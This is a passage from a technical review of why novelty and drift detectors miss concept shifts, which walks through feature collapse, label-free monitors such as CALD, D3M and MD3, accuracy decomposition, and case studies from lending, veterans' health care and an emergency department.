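| CIFAR-100 (80 known classes) | Classification and reconstruction | 0.724 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction task raised the oracle's AUROC by almost 8 points but the best ordinary detector's by only about 1. The encoder had kept more of the relevant information, but the detector could use very little of it.

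Li and colleagues did a similar analysis on a larger scale. They used four models trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), and two were vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each combination of model and image collection, the oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and novel images.

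On the harder collections, the oracle could not clearly separate normal from novel images. A linear oracle can miss a curved boundary that another classifier would find, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, an irreducible error that no feature-based detector can avoid. Garrepalli's oracles were random forests, which can find curved boundaries, but they also fell well short of perfect separation on CIFAR-100. Some information therefore does seem to be missing from the features, though how much is uncertain.

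Li and colleagues then measured how much irrelevant features hurt a standard detector. They computed the main directions in which the combined normal and novel features vary, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance. Removing the other directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, this almost closed the gap between the detector and the oracle.

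A simple calculation shows why extra directions make novel inputs so much harder to detect. Suppose the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a novel input differs from normal ones by five standard deviations in a single direction. This adds 25 to its squared distance from the average. Among normal inputs, the squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2d), where d is the number of directions. This standard deviation is 8 for 32 directions and 32 for 512, so the same novelty is obvious with 32 directions and easy to miss with 512. The AUROC falls from about 0.96 to about 0.7.

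An operator cannot pick the right directions in advance, because they depend on the novel data. For ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves more generally that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which novelties matter.

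Li and colleagues' simplest experiment isolates the missing-information problem. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the task had not required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

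Confidence scores also did poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on the three novel collections, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The highest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of the novel images. Confidence scores did even worse for a language model trained on text from many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The novel sentences all came from image captions, and at the same false-alarm rate the scores missed about 95% of them, as random guessing would. However, the task was the same for both kinds of text, so some of these misses may be harmless.

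### Larger and self-supervised encoders

If a narrow task leads an encoder to discard information, a broader task should lead it to discard less. Self-supervised encoders learn from images without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts, so their training puts less pressure on them to ignore differences that a particular set of classes does not require. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares several large image encoders without further training and finds that DINOv2, which is self-supervised, is the best for detection by a wide margin. Training it further on ImageNet-1k classification made detection worse on three of four collections of novel images. This is good evidence that the training task affects detection, because both versions started from the same encoder.

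Making the encoder larger has not by itself solved the problem. Li and colleagues tested twelve models of different sizes, including a very large version of DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest model still had more than 5 points of error that the linear oracle could not remove, and ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. Training data explains some of the apparent progress. Several of the best models had trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, so the "novel" objects were not really new to them.

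Another option is to train the model on examples of novelty. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A related method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on harmlessly altered images of familiar objects.

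### Constraints that preserve distance

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent feature collapse directly, by constraining the encoder to preserve distances approximately. The constraint has two sides:

L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

Here h is the encoder, d is the distance between two inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, the lower bound stops the encoder from mapping distinct inputs to the same features.

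Engineers usually limit how much each layer can stretch its input, a technique called spectral normalisation, and add connections that carry the input past each layer. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) recommends this approach, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that it gives better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods that also need only one pass through a single network, while matching the speed and accuracy of a standard network.

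If the lower bound holds for all inputs, the encoder loses no information, so the data-processing inequality is no longer an obstacle. But a detector may still miss the novelty. Suppose L₁ is 0.1 and a novel input lies 10 units from every normal one. Its features may be only 1 unit from those of a normal input, which is easy to overlook if normal features typically differ by 5. The choice of d is also a problem. If d measures pixel differences, a familiar object against a new background can be further from the training images than a new object against a familiar background.

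### Reconstruction and density

Detectors can avoid using a classifier's features. A model can instead learn to reconstruct normal inputs or estimate how probable they are, and neither task requires it to keep only the information that separates classes. In Garrepalli's experiments, reconstruction error worked very well on handwritten digits, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98, but reached only 0.58 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

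Detectors that rely on reconstruction error can miss novel inputs that are easy to reconstruct. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) analyse diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and prove that the average reconstruction error of novel inputs minus that of normal inputs is the sum of two terms. The first measures how poorly the model's training matches the novel inputs and is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise, and is negative when the novel ones are easier. If the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, novel inputs have a lower average error than normal ones, and the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

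Javid and colleagues illustrate this with normal data on two parallel sheets and novel data halfway between them. With heavy noise, a point could have come from either sheet, so the model's best estimate is near the middle. It therefore reconstructs the novel points better than the normal ones, even though it has learned the normal data perfectly. Li and colleagues found something similar in a real diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which often accurately reconstructed pictures of textures that it had not been trained on.

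Researchers disagree about whether a better model of P(X) would solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of generative models to errors in the estimated probabilities. Li and colleagues argue that even perfect probabilities are the wrong quantity, because a detector should compare how likely an input is under the novel distribution with how likely it is under the normal one. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal values scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left, in effect scores higher values as more novel, which gives 0.92. It does better only because the novel values happen to be high, and if they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08. The example shows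 that the best detector depends on the novelty, but it gives an operator who knows nothing about the novelty no reason to prefer the worse model.

Recent methods do better by combining signals. Javid and colleagues add a measure of how strongly a diffusion model's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Across 12 pairs of image collections, their method had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. On harder pairs of similar collections, its average was 0.835. Results varied widely, however, and a model trained on CIFAR-100 detected photographs of faces with an AUROC of only 0.544.

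### The cost of keeping more detail

These remedies all try to preserve more of the input, but almost every new input is novel in some detail. A detector that responded to every difference would raise an alarm for each new camera or change of lighting. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is on average a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that accurately learned these frequencies would treat an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat. That would be a mistake if the purpose was to find animals other than cats and dogs. An encoder that ignored breeds would be better for that purpose, but it could not detect a new breed.

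So the encoder's designer has to decide which differences count, which is a decision about the frame. In the courier example, the lender could add occupation to the features, but it would then also get alarms for other rare occupations that have nothing to do with repayment. The designer also has good reason to discard some details, because a classifier should give the same answer when an object moves slightly or the picture is a little noisy. Li and colleagues note that this stability conflicts with using the same classifier's predictions to detect such changes.

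### The case for feature-based detection

Modern encoders may retain far more than these arguments imply. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on large encoders. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the most suitable method with EVA02-L, one of the best encoders, missed 1.2% of the images in a collection of plants and 16.9% in NINCO, a carefully checked set of novel objects. Such a detector could greatly benefit a real system whose novel inputs are mostly obvious.

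Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder test. They made it difficult by using 655 images from ImageNet's test collection that the original labellers had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. One image, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The best combination of encoder and detection method missed 64.4% of the images.

A further experiment with vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, makes this a reply to the critics. The detector compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and raises an alarm if the other names match too well. Without the other names, the best result for SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest of these models, was to miss 71.8% of the novel objects. With the correct names of those objects on the list, it missed only 6.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the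 features suffice and that the remaining problem is to choose the list.

The critics can accept much of this. Li and colleagues also found that large encoders contain more information than detectors use, and that using it requires knowledge of the novelty. The disagreement is over whether someone can supply that knowledge in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues made some progress by asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, such as similar species or instruments. This reduced the share of images missed by the same vision-language model to about 51%, while a list from a general dictionary reduced it only to about 69%. The method is promising where people can guess what kinds of novelty to expect. But all the novel objects in this test have names, and vision-language models learn from text that describes images, so the result is weaker evidence about novelties that people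 seldom describe, such as a faint artefact in a medical scan.

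## Experiments that change the correct answers and keep the inputs

An encoder that keeps more detail does not help detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs contain no sign of the shift. Researchers have checked this by changing the correct answers in real datasets and running detectors on the unchanged inputs.

### Permuted labels

Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own monitor, CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch. On ten datasets, they relabelled every case in the new batch by permuting the classes. With two classes, this swaps the labels, so a model that was right 99% of the time is now right 1% of the time.

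On nine of the ten datasets, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its level without any shift, while the accuracy of the underlying model fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also injected label shifts by changing how common each class was. CALD detected these on seven datasets, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00. Five of the ten datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, label shift | AUROC, concept shift | Accuracy lost in the concept shift |
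|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| UCI Heart Disease | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |

CALD missed the label shift on Bank Marketing because the inputs of the two classes overlap heavily, so changing the class proportions hardly changes P(X). On UCI Heart Disease, a quirk of the data split gave an AUROC of 0.88 even without a shift, so the right baseline is the no-shift column rather than 0.5. The label shifts barely changed the model's accuracy, so CALD responded strongly to shifts that had little effect on accuracy and not at all to shifts that severely reduced it.

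Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, is the exception. The evaluation sampled cases by class, so relabelling slightly changed the mix of inputs. For example, suppose a sampler takes 60 plots labelled spruce and 40 labelled pine. If the two labels are swapped, the same quotas produce 60 plots that look like pine and 40 that look like spruce. According to Nguyen and colleagues, CALD detected this change in the inputs and not the concept shift itself.

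### Flipped loan outcomes

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a similar test on 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict default, then used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. The monitors tracked the model's scores, the borrowers' features, the entropy of the predictions and the model's confidence.

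Solozobov first flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, starting with 3% in 2009 and reaching 25% from 2013 onward. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings every year as they did without the flips. Solozobov then left the outcomes alone and added random noise to three features, including income. The index of change in the features rose by up to 1.84; the industry often treats 0.2 as a sign of drift. Combining this noise with flipped outcomes gave the same readings as the noise alone.

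The noise changed P(Y|X) as well as the inputs, as Solozobov acknowledges, because a noisy income figure is a weaker predictor of whether the borrower will repay. It was therefore not a pure covariate shift, but the monitors could respond only to the change in the inputs.

The large response to the noise also overstates how useful the monitors would have been to a lender. Borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that all four monitors were above their alarm thresholds from 2012 onwards, even without an injected shift. In 2013, the system gave the same "critical" rating whether the data had noise, flipped outcomes, both or neither. The noise stood out only when compared with a noise-free copy of the same data, which no real lender has.

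Both experiments verify a theorem. The monitors' readings depend only on the inputs, so the results could hardly have been different unless the code leaked labels or, as with Covertype, the setup changed the inputs. Solozobov therefore calls the zero result a "structural verification". Neither experiment shows how common pure concept shift is in practice, because the researchers created the shifts themselves.

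### Forced disagreement

Several label-free methods try to flag only harmful shifts. The equal-marginals proof applies to them too, but when P(X) does change, they may be better than a plain comparison of inputs at telling which shifts are harmful. To do this, each method must assume something about where the model will be wrong.

Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) trains new versions of a model to disagree with the original on a new batch while still agreeing with it on the training data. Disagreement is difficult on familiar inputs because the training data largely determine the answers. On unfamiliar inputs, models that fit the training data equally well can give different answers, so the original model's answer is partly a guess. The method assumes that the model's new mistakes will be on unfamiliar inputs.

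Detectron needs the training data and a round of retraining for every check. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper method called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. Train the model so that its last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input, instead of a single output.
2. Take many batches of normal data. For each batch, sample several alternative sets of predictions, measure how often each disagrees with the model's main predictions, and record the highest disagreement rate.
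3. Do the same for a new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate is unusual compared with the recorded ones.

Detectron and D3M can detect some harmful shifts from very few inputs. When a model trained to find cancer in tissue images received images from a different hospital, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time and D3M 89%, with batches of ten images and a false-alarm rate of 10%. None of the six other methods exceeded 42%. On a subtly different version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with batches of 50, the rates were 83% for Detectron and 74% for D3M. But a simpler method sometimes does better. On heart disease records from different hospitals, also with batches of 50, a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones detected the shift 98% of the time, compared with 82% for Detectron and 69% for D3M.

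D3M also did well on a benign shift. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on other age groups, performance fell and D3M raised alarms, as did the other methods.

CALD, a later method from some of the same researchers, retrains a model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on old cases. The first goal should interfere more with the second if the new batch is familiar. Nguyen and colleagues proved that relying on this interference works for extreme shifts, but their theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. They also measured the interference directly, and it was stronger for familiar batches on nine of the ten.

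The main benchmark tested CALD on two prediction models. With the better model for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of harmful batches on six of the seven datasets and 71% on the seventh. On benign shifts, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven datasets, but it almost always raised a false alarm on two others.

### Confidence and predicted errors

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is correct in about 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. The average confidence of a calibrated model is therefore an estimate of its accuracy. The earlier lender's model is right for about 95% of type A applicants and 75% of type B applicants. If the share of type A applicants falls from 50% to 30%, the model's average confidence and accuracy both fall from 85% to 81%.

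This works only if the model stays calibrated on the new data. That is an assumption about P(Y|X), and the closure of the large employer would break it. Solozobov cites 2024 work by Kivimäki and colleagues, who found that confidence can approximate a model's real performance well, but that calibration breaks down when drift is severe.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same idea to reduce CALD's false alarms. They calculated

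confidence drop = (average probability given to the correct label on old data) − (average highest class probability on the new batch)

and raised an alarm only if both CALD and the confidence drop crossed their thresholds. Across seven benign shifts, this increased the average rate of correct silence from 0.50 to 0.83. Across eight harmful ones, the average detection rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.77.

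Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that the confidence drop was a more useful signal than CALD in this experiment. On its own, it raised no alarm on 76% of benign batches and detected 97% of harmful ones. Adding CALD slightly reduced false alarms but caused the detector to miss considerably more harmful batches. Nguyen and colleagues still treat CALD as the main signal because its false-alarm rate has a proven limit. They also warn that an overconfident model could suppress true alarms. On Bank Marketing, by contrast, confidence collapsed although accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so the combined detector still raised false alarms on 77% of those batches.

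Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Solozobov reports that Amoukou and colleagues did this in 2024, using the predicted errors in place of real ones, which let them separate harmful shifts from benign ones. For example, if a lender's old records show that its model is often wrong about applicants with irregular incomes, the second model will predict more errors when such applicants become more common. The second model estimates which cases the first gets wrong, the part of the accuracy-gap identity that comparing inputs alone leaves out. But this assumes that the old pattern of mistakes still holds. If type A applicants suddenly start to default, the second model will still predict few errors for them.

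### Margin density and imitation

In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) track the share of inputs that fall near a classifier's decision boundary, where it is least certain. They call this share the margin density and their method MD3. It is meant for classifiers that rely on many features. Suppose a spam filter uses both the wording and the sender of an email. If spammers change their wording but not their addresses, the two kinds of evidence conflict, and more emails fall near the boundary. When the margin density changes enough, MD3 obtains labels for some inputs and retrains the classifier only if they show that accuracy has fallen.

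To test MD3, Sethi and Kantardzic altered six datasets by shuffling the values of some features within one class. When they shuffled the quarter of features most useful for classification, accuracy dropped, and MD3 detected the change on all six datasets, with one false alarm. When they shuffled the least useful quarter, accuracy hardly changed and MD3 raised no alarms. HDDDM, a detector that compares only feature distributions, raised at least one false alarm on every dataset in that second test. On four streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data, MD3 kept accuracy within about 1 point, on average, of a detector that had every label, while using about 88% fewer labels.

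MD3 can miss a harmful shift that a simpler detector would find. In one artificial example, all the features moved at once and the new inputs landed far from the classifier's boundary, on the wrong side. The classifier's error rate rose by 50 points, but the margin density changed by no more than 5. HDDDM's measure of change in the features was 0.69, where 1 would mean no overlap between old and new inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic changes rare in practice and recommend specialised novelty detectors for them.

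*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the predictions of the main model, the teacher, and then monitors how often the two disagree on new inputs. The student learned to imitate the teacher on the old data, so it may do so poorly on new kinds of input. Disagreement is a sign of harm only if the teacher tends to make errors on the inputs where the two disagree.

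When STUDD raised an alarm, the model was retrained on recent labelled data. Performance was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the correct labels and 1 for perfect agreement. On readings from insects flying through a laser, with an abrupt change added, STUDD achieved a kappa of 0.79, the same as a detector with access to all labels. A model that was never updated achieved 0.56. On bicycle rental data, STUDD raised no alarm and its kappa was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the detector with labels. But the rental data are not a clean example of pure concept shift, because another detector that tracked the features raised alarms almost continuously, so STUDD may simply have missed a change that was visible in the features.

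### Why some methods appear to detect concept drift

Several of these papers describe their methods as detecting concept drift without labels, and Sethi and Kantardzic write that theirs can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)". One reason for these claims is that the broad definition of concept drift includes any change in the data. Another is that the drifts in the experiments also changed P(X).

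Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled features within one class, which changed that class's inputs. HDDDM, which uses neither labels nor the classifier, detected the change on all six datasets where accuracy fell. The abrupt change in the insect data was also a change in the features. The STUDD paper acknowledges that without labels a method can use only P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Tan and colleagues tested their label-free detector in simulations that changed the mean, variance or covariance of the inputs and included no outcomes.

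A fairer test has to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, using seven real datasets and 50 random trials for each kind of drift. In one kind, they permuted the columns of the data, so values for one feature appeared under another. In a second, they dropped every case in which a randomly chosen feature was above its median. In a third, they gave all cases of one class the label of another and left the inputs unchanged. The scores below are for abrupt changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected, and ranges from 0 to 1.

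| Detector | What it tracks | F1, columns permuted | F1, cases dropped | F1, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ABCD | The model's errors | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| SEED | The model's errors | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| STUDD | Disagreement between student and teacher | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same detection algorithm on different data. When run on the inputs, the algorithm detected permuted columns almost perfectly but never detected swapped labels. It detected some of both when run on the model's errors, which require labels. If the benchmark had included only permuted columns, ABCD(X) would have looked like an excellent detector of concept drift.

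STUDD's score of 0.11 for swapped labels is consistent with the equal-marginals proof. In this benchmark, the classifier kept learning from the new labels after each prediction, so the swap could change the teacher's behaviour and thus its disagreement with the student. Some alarms may also have come at the right time by luck. A detector called GMA raised alarms so often that it caught every swap, and it scored 0.15 even though the great majority of its alarms were false.

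Solozobov reports a similar finding from a 2024 benchmark in which Lukats and colleagues compared detectors that use no labels. These detectors could not find a change in P(Y|X) unless a covariate shift came with it.

Input-novelty detectors can miss drift even when P(X) changes. ABCD(X) scored only 0.02 on drift created by dropping every case above the median of a feature, which removes about half of the cases.

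## Evidence from deployed systems and real datasets

Researchers who swap the labels in a dataset know that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, but in real data they have to infer such a change from the records. How much operators should worry that input-novelty detectors miss these changes depends on how often the changes occur in practice and whether the inputs usually change at the same time.

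### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of accuracy between changed inputs and a changed relationship. The old and new relationships are comparable only for inputs that occur in both datasets. The method therefore uses a "shared distribution" S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

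s(x) ∝ p₀(x) · p₁(x) / (p₀(x) + p₁(x))

Let R₀(x) be the model's error rate on input x before the change, and R₁(x) its error rate on the same input afterwards. Then

new error − old error = (E_S[R₀] − E_P₀[R₀]) + E_S[R₁ − R₀] + (E_P₁[R₁] − E_S[R₁])

The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes the relationship, so it measures the loss from the change in P(Y|X). The other two terms change only the inputs. The first is large if cases that were already difficult have become more common, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that used to be rare or absent.

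Cai and colleagues estimate these averages by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then giving the most weight to the cases it classifies least confidently. The method needs labels from both datasets, so it can explain a loss only after outcomes are known.

Suppose the large employer closes and repayment among the lender's type A applicants falls from 90% to 50%, as before, but type A's share of applicants also rises from 50% to 70%. The shared distribution is then 61% type A.

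| Inputs | Relationship | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10% |
| Shared | Old | 10% |
| Shared | New | 34% |
| New | New | 38% |

The error rate rises by 28 percentage points, and the method attributes about 24 of them (87%) to the changed relationship. Yet an input-novelty detector that compared batches would easily detect the extra type A applicants. So a change in the inputs can still be detectable even when most of the loss is attributed to a change in P(Y|X).

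Cai and colleagues also show that the choice of encoder can change how a loss is divided between the terms. They trained a land-use classifier on satellite images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. With ordinary training, the method attributed most of the loss to changed features. A second classifier's encoder was trained to make old and new images hard to tell apart. The method attributed less of this classifier's loss to changed features and much more to a changed relationship between features and labels. A detector that used the second encoder's features would have had less change to find, even though the second classifier was no more accurate on the new images.

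### WhyShift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five datasets, three from US census surveys and two from traffic records, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Most comparisons in the resulting collection, WhyShift, are between places, such as training a model in one state and testing it in another. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed input–output relationship accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of cases, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear, because the paper uses 169 both for the pairs with large losses and for all the pairs it considered.

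Six of the comparisons show how much the shares vary:

| Old data → new data | What the model predicts | Accuracy lost | Share from changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 points | 100% |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 points | 82% |
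| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 points | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |

Only the last row compares two periods in the same place, as a monitor of a deployed system normally does. In that row, most of the loss came from changed inputs. One example cannot establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to apply the 87% figure to systems that run in the same place over time.

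The selection also favours large losses. Liu and colleagues found that, in five popular benchmarks that compare demographic groups, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained for it. The input–output relationship in those datasets seems to have been mostly the same for both groups.

Later work supports the original finding but doesn't test it independently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, and the 2025 revision covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift, but the authors and method largely overlap with those of the first study. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 shifts between regions in the three census datasets. According to the paper, changed inputs are the more common problem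 for images because people label the same picture consistently, whereas tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome.

### Unrecorded variables

A missing variable can make a changed population look like a changed relationship. Suppose that in every state, 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs. If graduates make up 20% of otherwise similar people in one state and 50% in another, the employment rates for those people are 64% and 70%. In a dataset that does not record education, P(Y|X) therefore differs between the two states, even though education has the same effect on employment in both.

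Cai and colleagues built a case like this from census records. They left education out of a model that predicts employment, trained it in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and using the method, they attributed much of the loss to a change in the input–output relationship. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

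Liu and colleagues identified a variable that was already missing from their dataset. They found that outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated workers in fields such as business and education. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added a measure of English proficiency from the original survey, which reduced the model's loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable gave no significant improvement when they moved the model from California to South Dakota.

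An operator whose data lack the variable still faces a concept shift. But recording that variable for each case may turn it into a visible input shift, as with the lender's short application form. WhyShift's high shares may therefore partly reflect how few features the datasets include. The income data, for instance, have only nine.

### Risk scores for American veterans

A risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration is a fairly clear example of outcomes changing before most of the inputs did. The score estimates the probability that a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. The agency trained the model on 2016 records and deployed it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of over five million patients each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with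 the patients' later outcomes.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Patients who died or entered hospital | Same outcome among the top 10% by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 14.2% |

Between the first two rows, the outcome became about a fifth less common while the average prediction stayed the same. The patients' average age was 62.1 in both years, and the recorded rates of dementia, heart failure and cancer barely changed. Kolla and colleagues did not run a separate test of all the inputs for that year, so some may have shifted unnoticed. But they found no notable input shifts from 2016 to 2018. Most of the shifts they did find appeared between December 2019 and December 2020, in variables such as telehealth use, office visits and hospital stays.

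The outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, about nine months before the scores in which most of the input shifts appeared. The true gap may have been shorter, because the study compares only one December with the next. The 90 days ran into March 2020, which also suggests that the start of the COVID-19 pandemic contributed.

The input shifts did not explain the decline very well, even after they appeared. When Kolla and colleagues removed the shifted and most influential variables and retrained the model on the 2016 records, its performance deteriorated just as much. Counting the patients above the high-risk threshold would not have revealed the decline either, because the agency ranks patients by percentile and about 10% are always in the top group.

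According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, a heart surgery model called EuroSCORE quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes were improving so fast. The article also cites nine real examples in which staff changed how they measured an input, so the recorded number came to mean something different and the model's probabilities became inaccurate.

### Six years of alarms in an emergency department

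Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used records from an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a patient would be admitted, using the information available at triage. They then tested it on records from every quarter from 2018 to 2023, without using it in live care.

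One of their input monitors was the population stability index, which sorts values into bins and adds up

(new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

over all the bins. If the share of type A applicants rises from 50% to 70%, the index is 0.17. Williams and colleagues treated values above 0.25 as a high degree of instability. The patients' main complaint exceeded that level in all but one of the 24 quarters.

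Despite these alarms, the model still ranked patients as well as before. The probability that it ranked an admitted patient above a discharged one was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But its predicted probabilities became less accurate. The average gap between predicted and actual admission rates rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the predicted number of beds was off by an average of 7.4 per day. Retraining every six months reduced the bed error to 4.0.

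The input alarms correctly detected that the data had changed, and the change harmed bed planning, though not patient ranking. But the alarms were a poor guide to when the model would deteriorate. In 2018, the original model still performed about as well as the retrained ones, and most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Williams and colleagues attribute the worsening probabilities to changed inputs, but the study does not separate that effect from a change in P(Y|X), which would also worsen the probabilities.

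The evidence from credit and fraud is less direct. Solozobov used artificial concept shifts in the Lending Club data, and a companion study of fraudulent transactions took the same approach, so neither study shows how often lenders and banks face harmful changes in the input–output relationship while the inputs stay stable.

### Significant tests and stable forecasts

Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) found the opposite problem in three sales-forecasting models already in use, where tests detected differences in the data but none mattered in operation. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* compares training data with production data from March 2022 using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Every test reported was highly significant, but the forecasts' errors stayed stable.

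The size of the datasets explains much of this. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test raises an alarm if the gap exceeds about

1.36 · √(2/n)

where n is the number of cases in each sample. For the smallest of the three datasets, with 332,000 cases, the threshold is 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point. For the largest, with 13.5 million, it is 0.0005. On 20 March, the gap for one model's predictions was 0.065, about 20 times its threshold, yet the two curves looked much alike. Eck and colleagues suggest also reporting a measure of overlap between the distributions, because it does not become more sensitive merely as the samples grow.

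The study covers only about one to three weeks per model, and no forecast got meaningfully worse in that time. It is therefore good evidence that statistical significance is a poor alarm threshold for large datasets, but it cannot show whether the same monitors would have caught a harmful shift.

### Which failures get published

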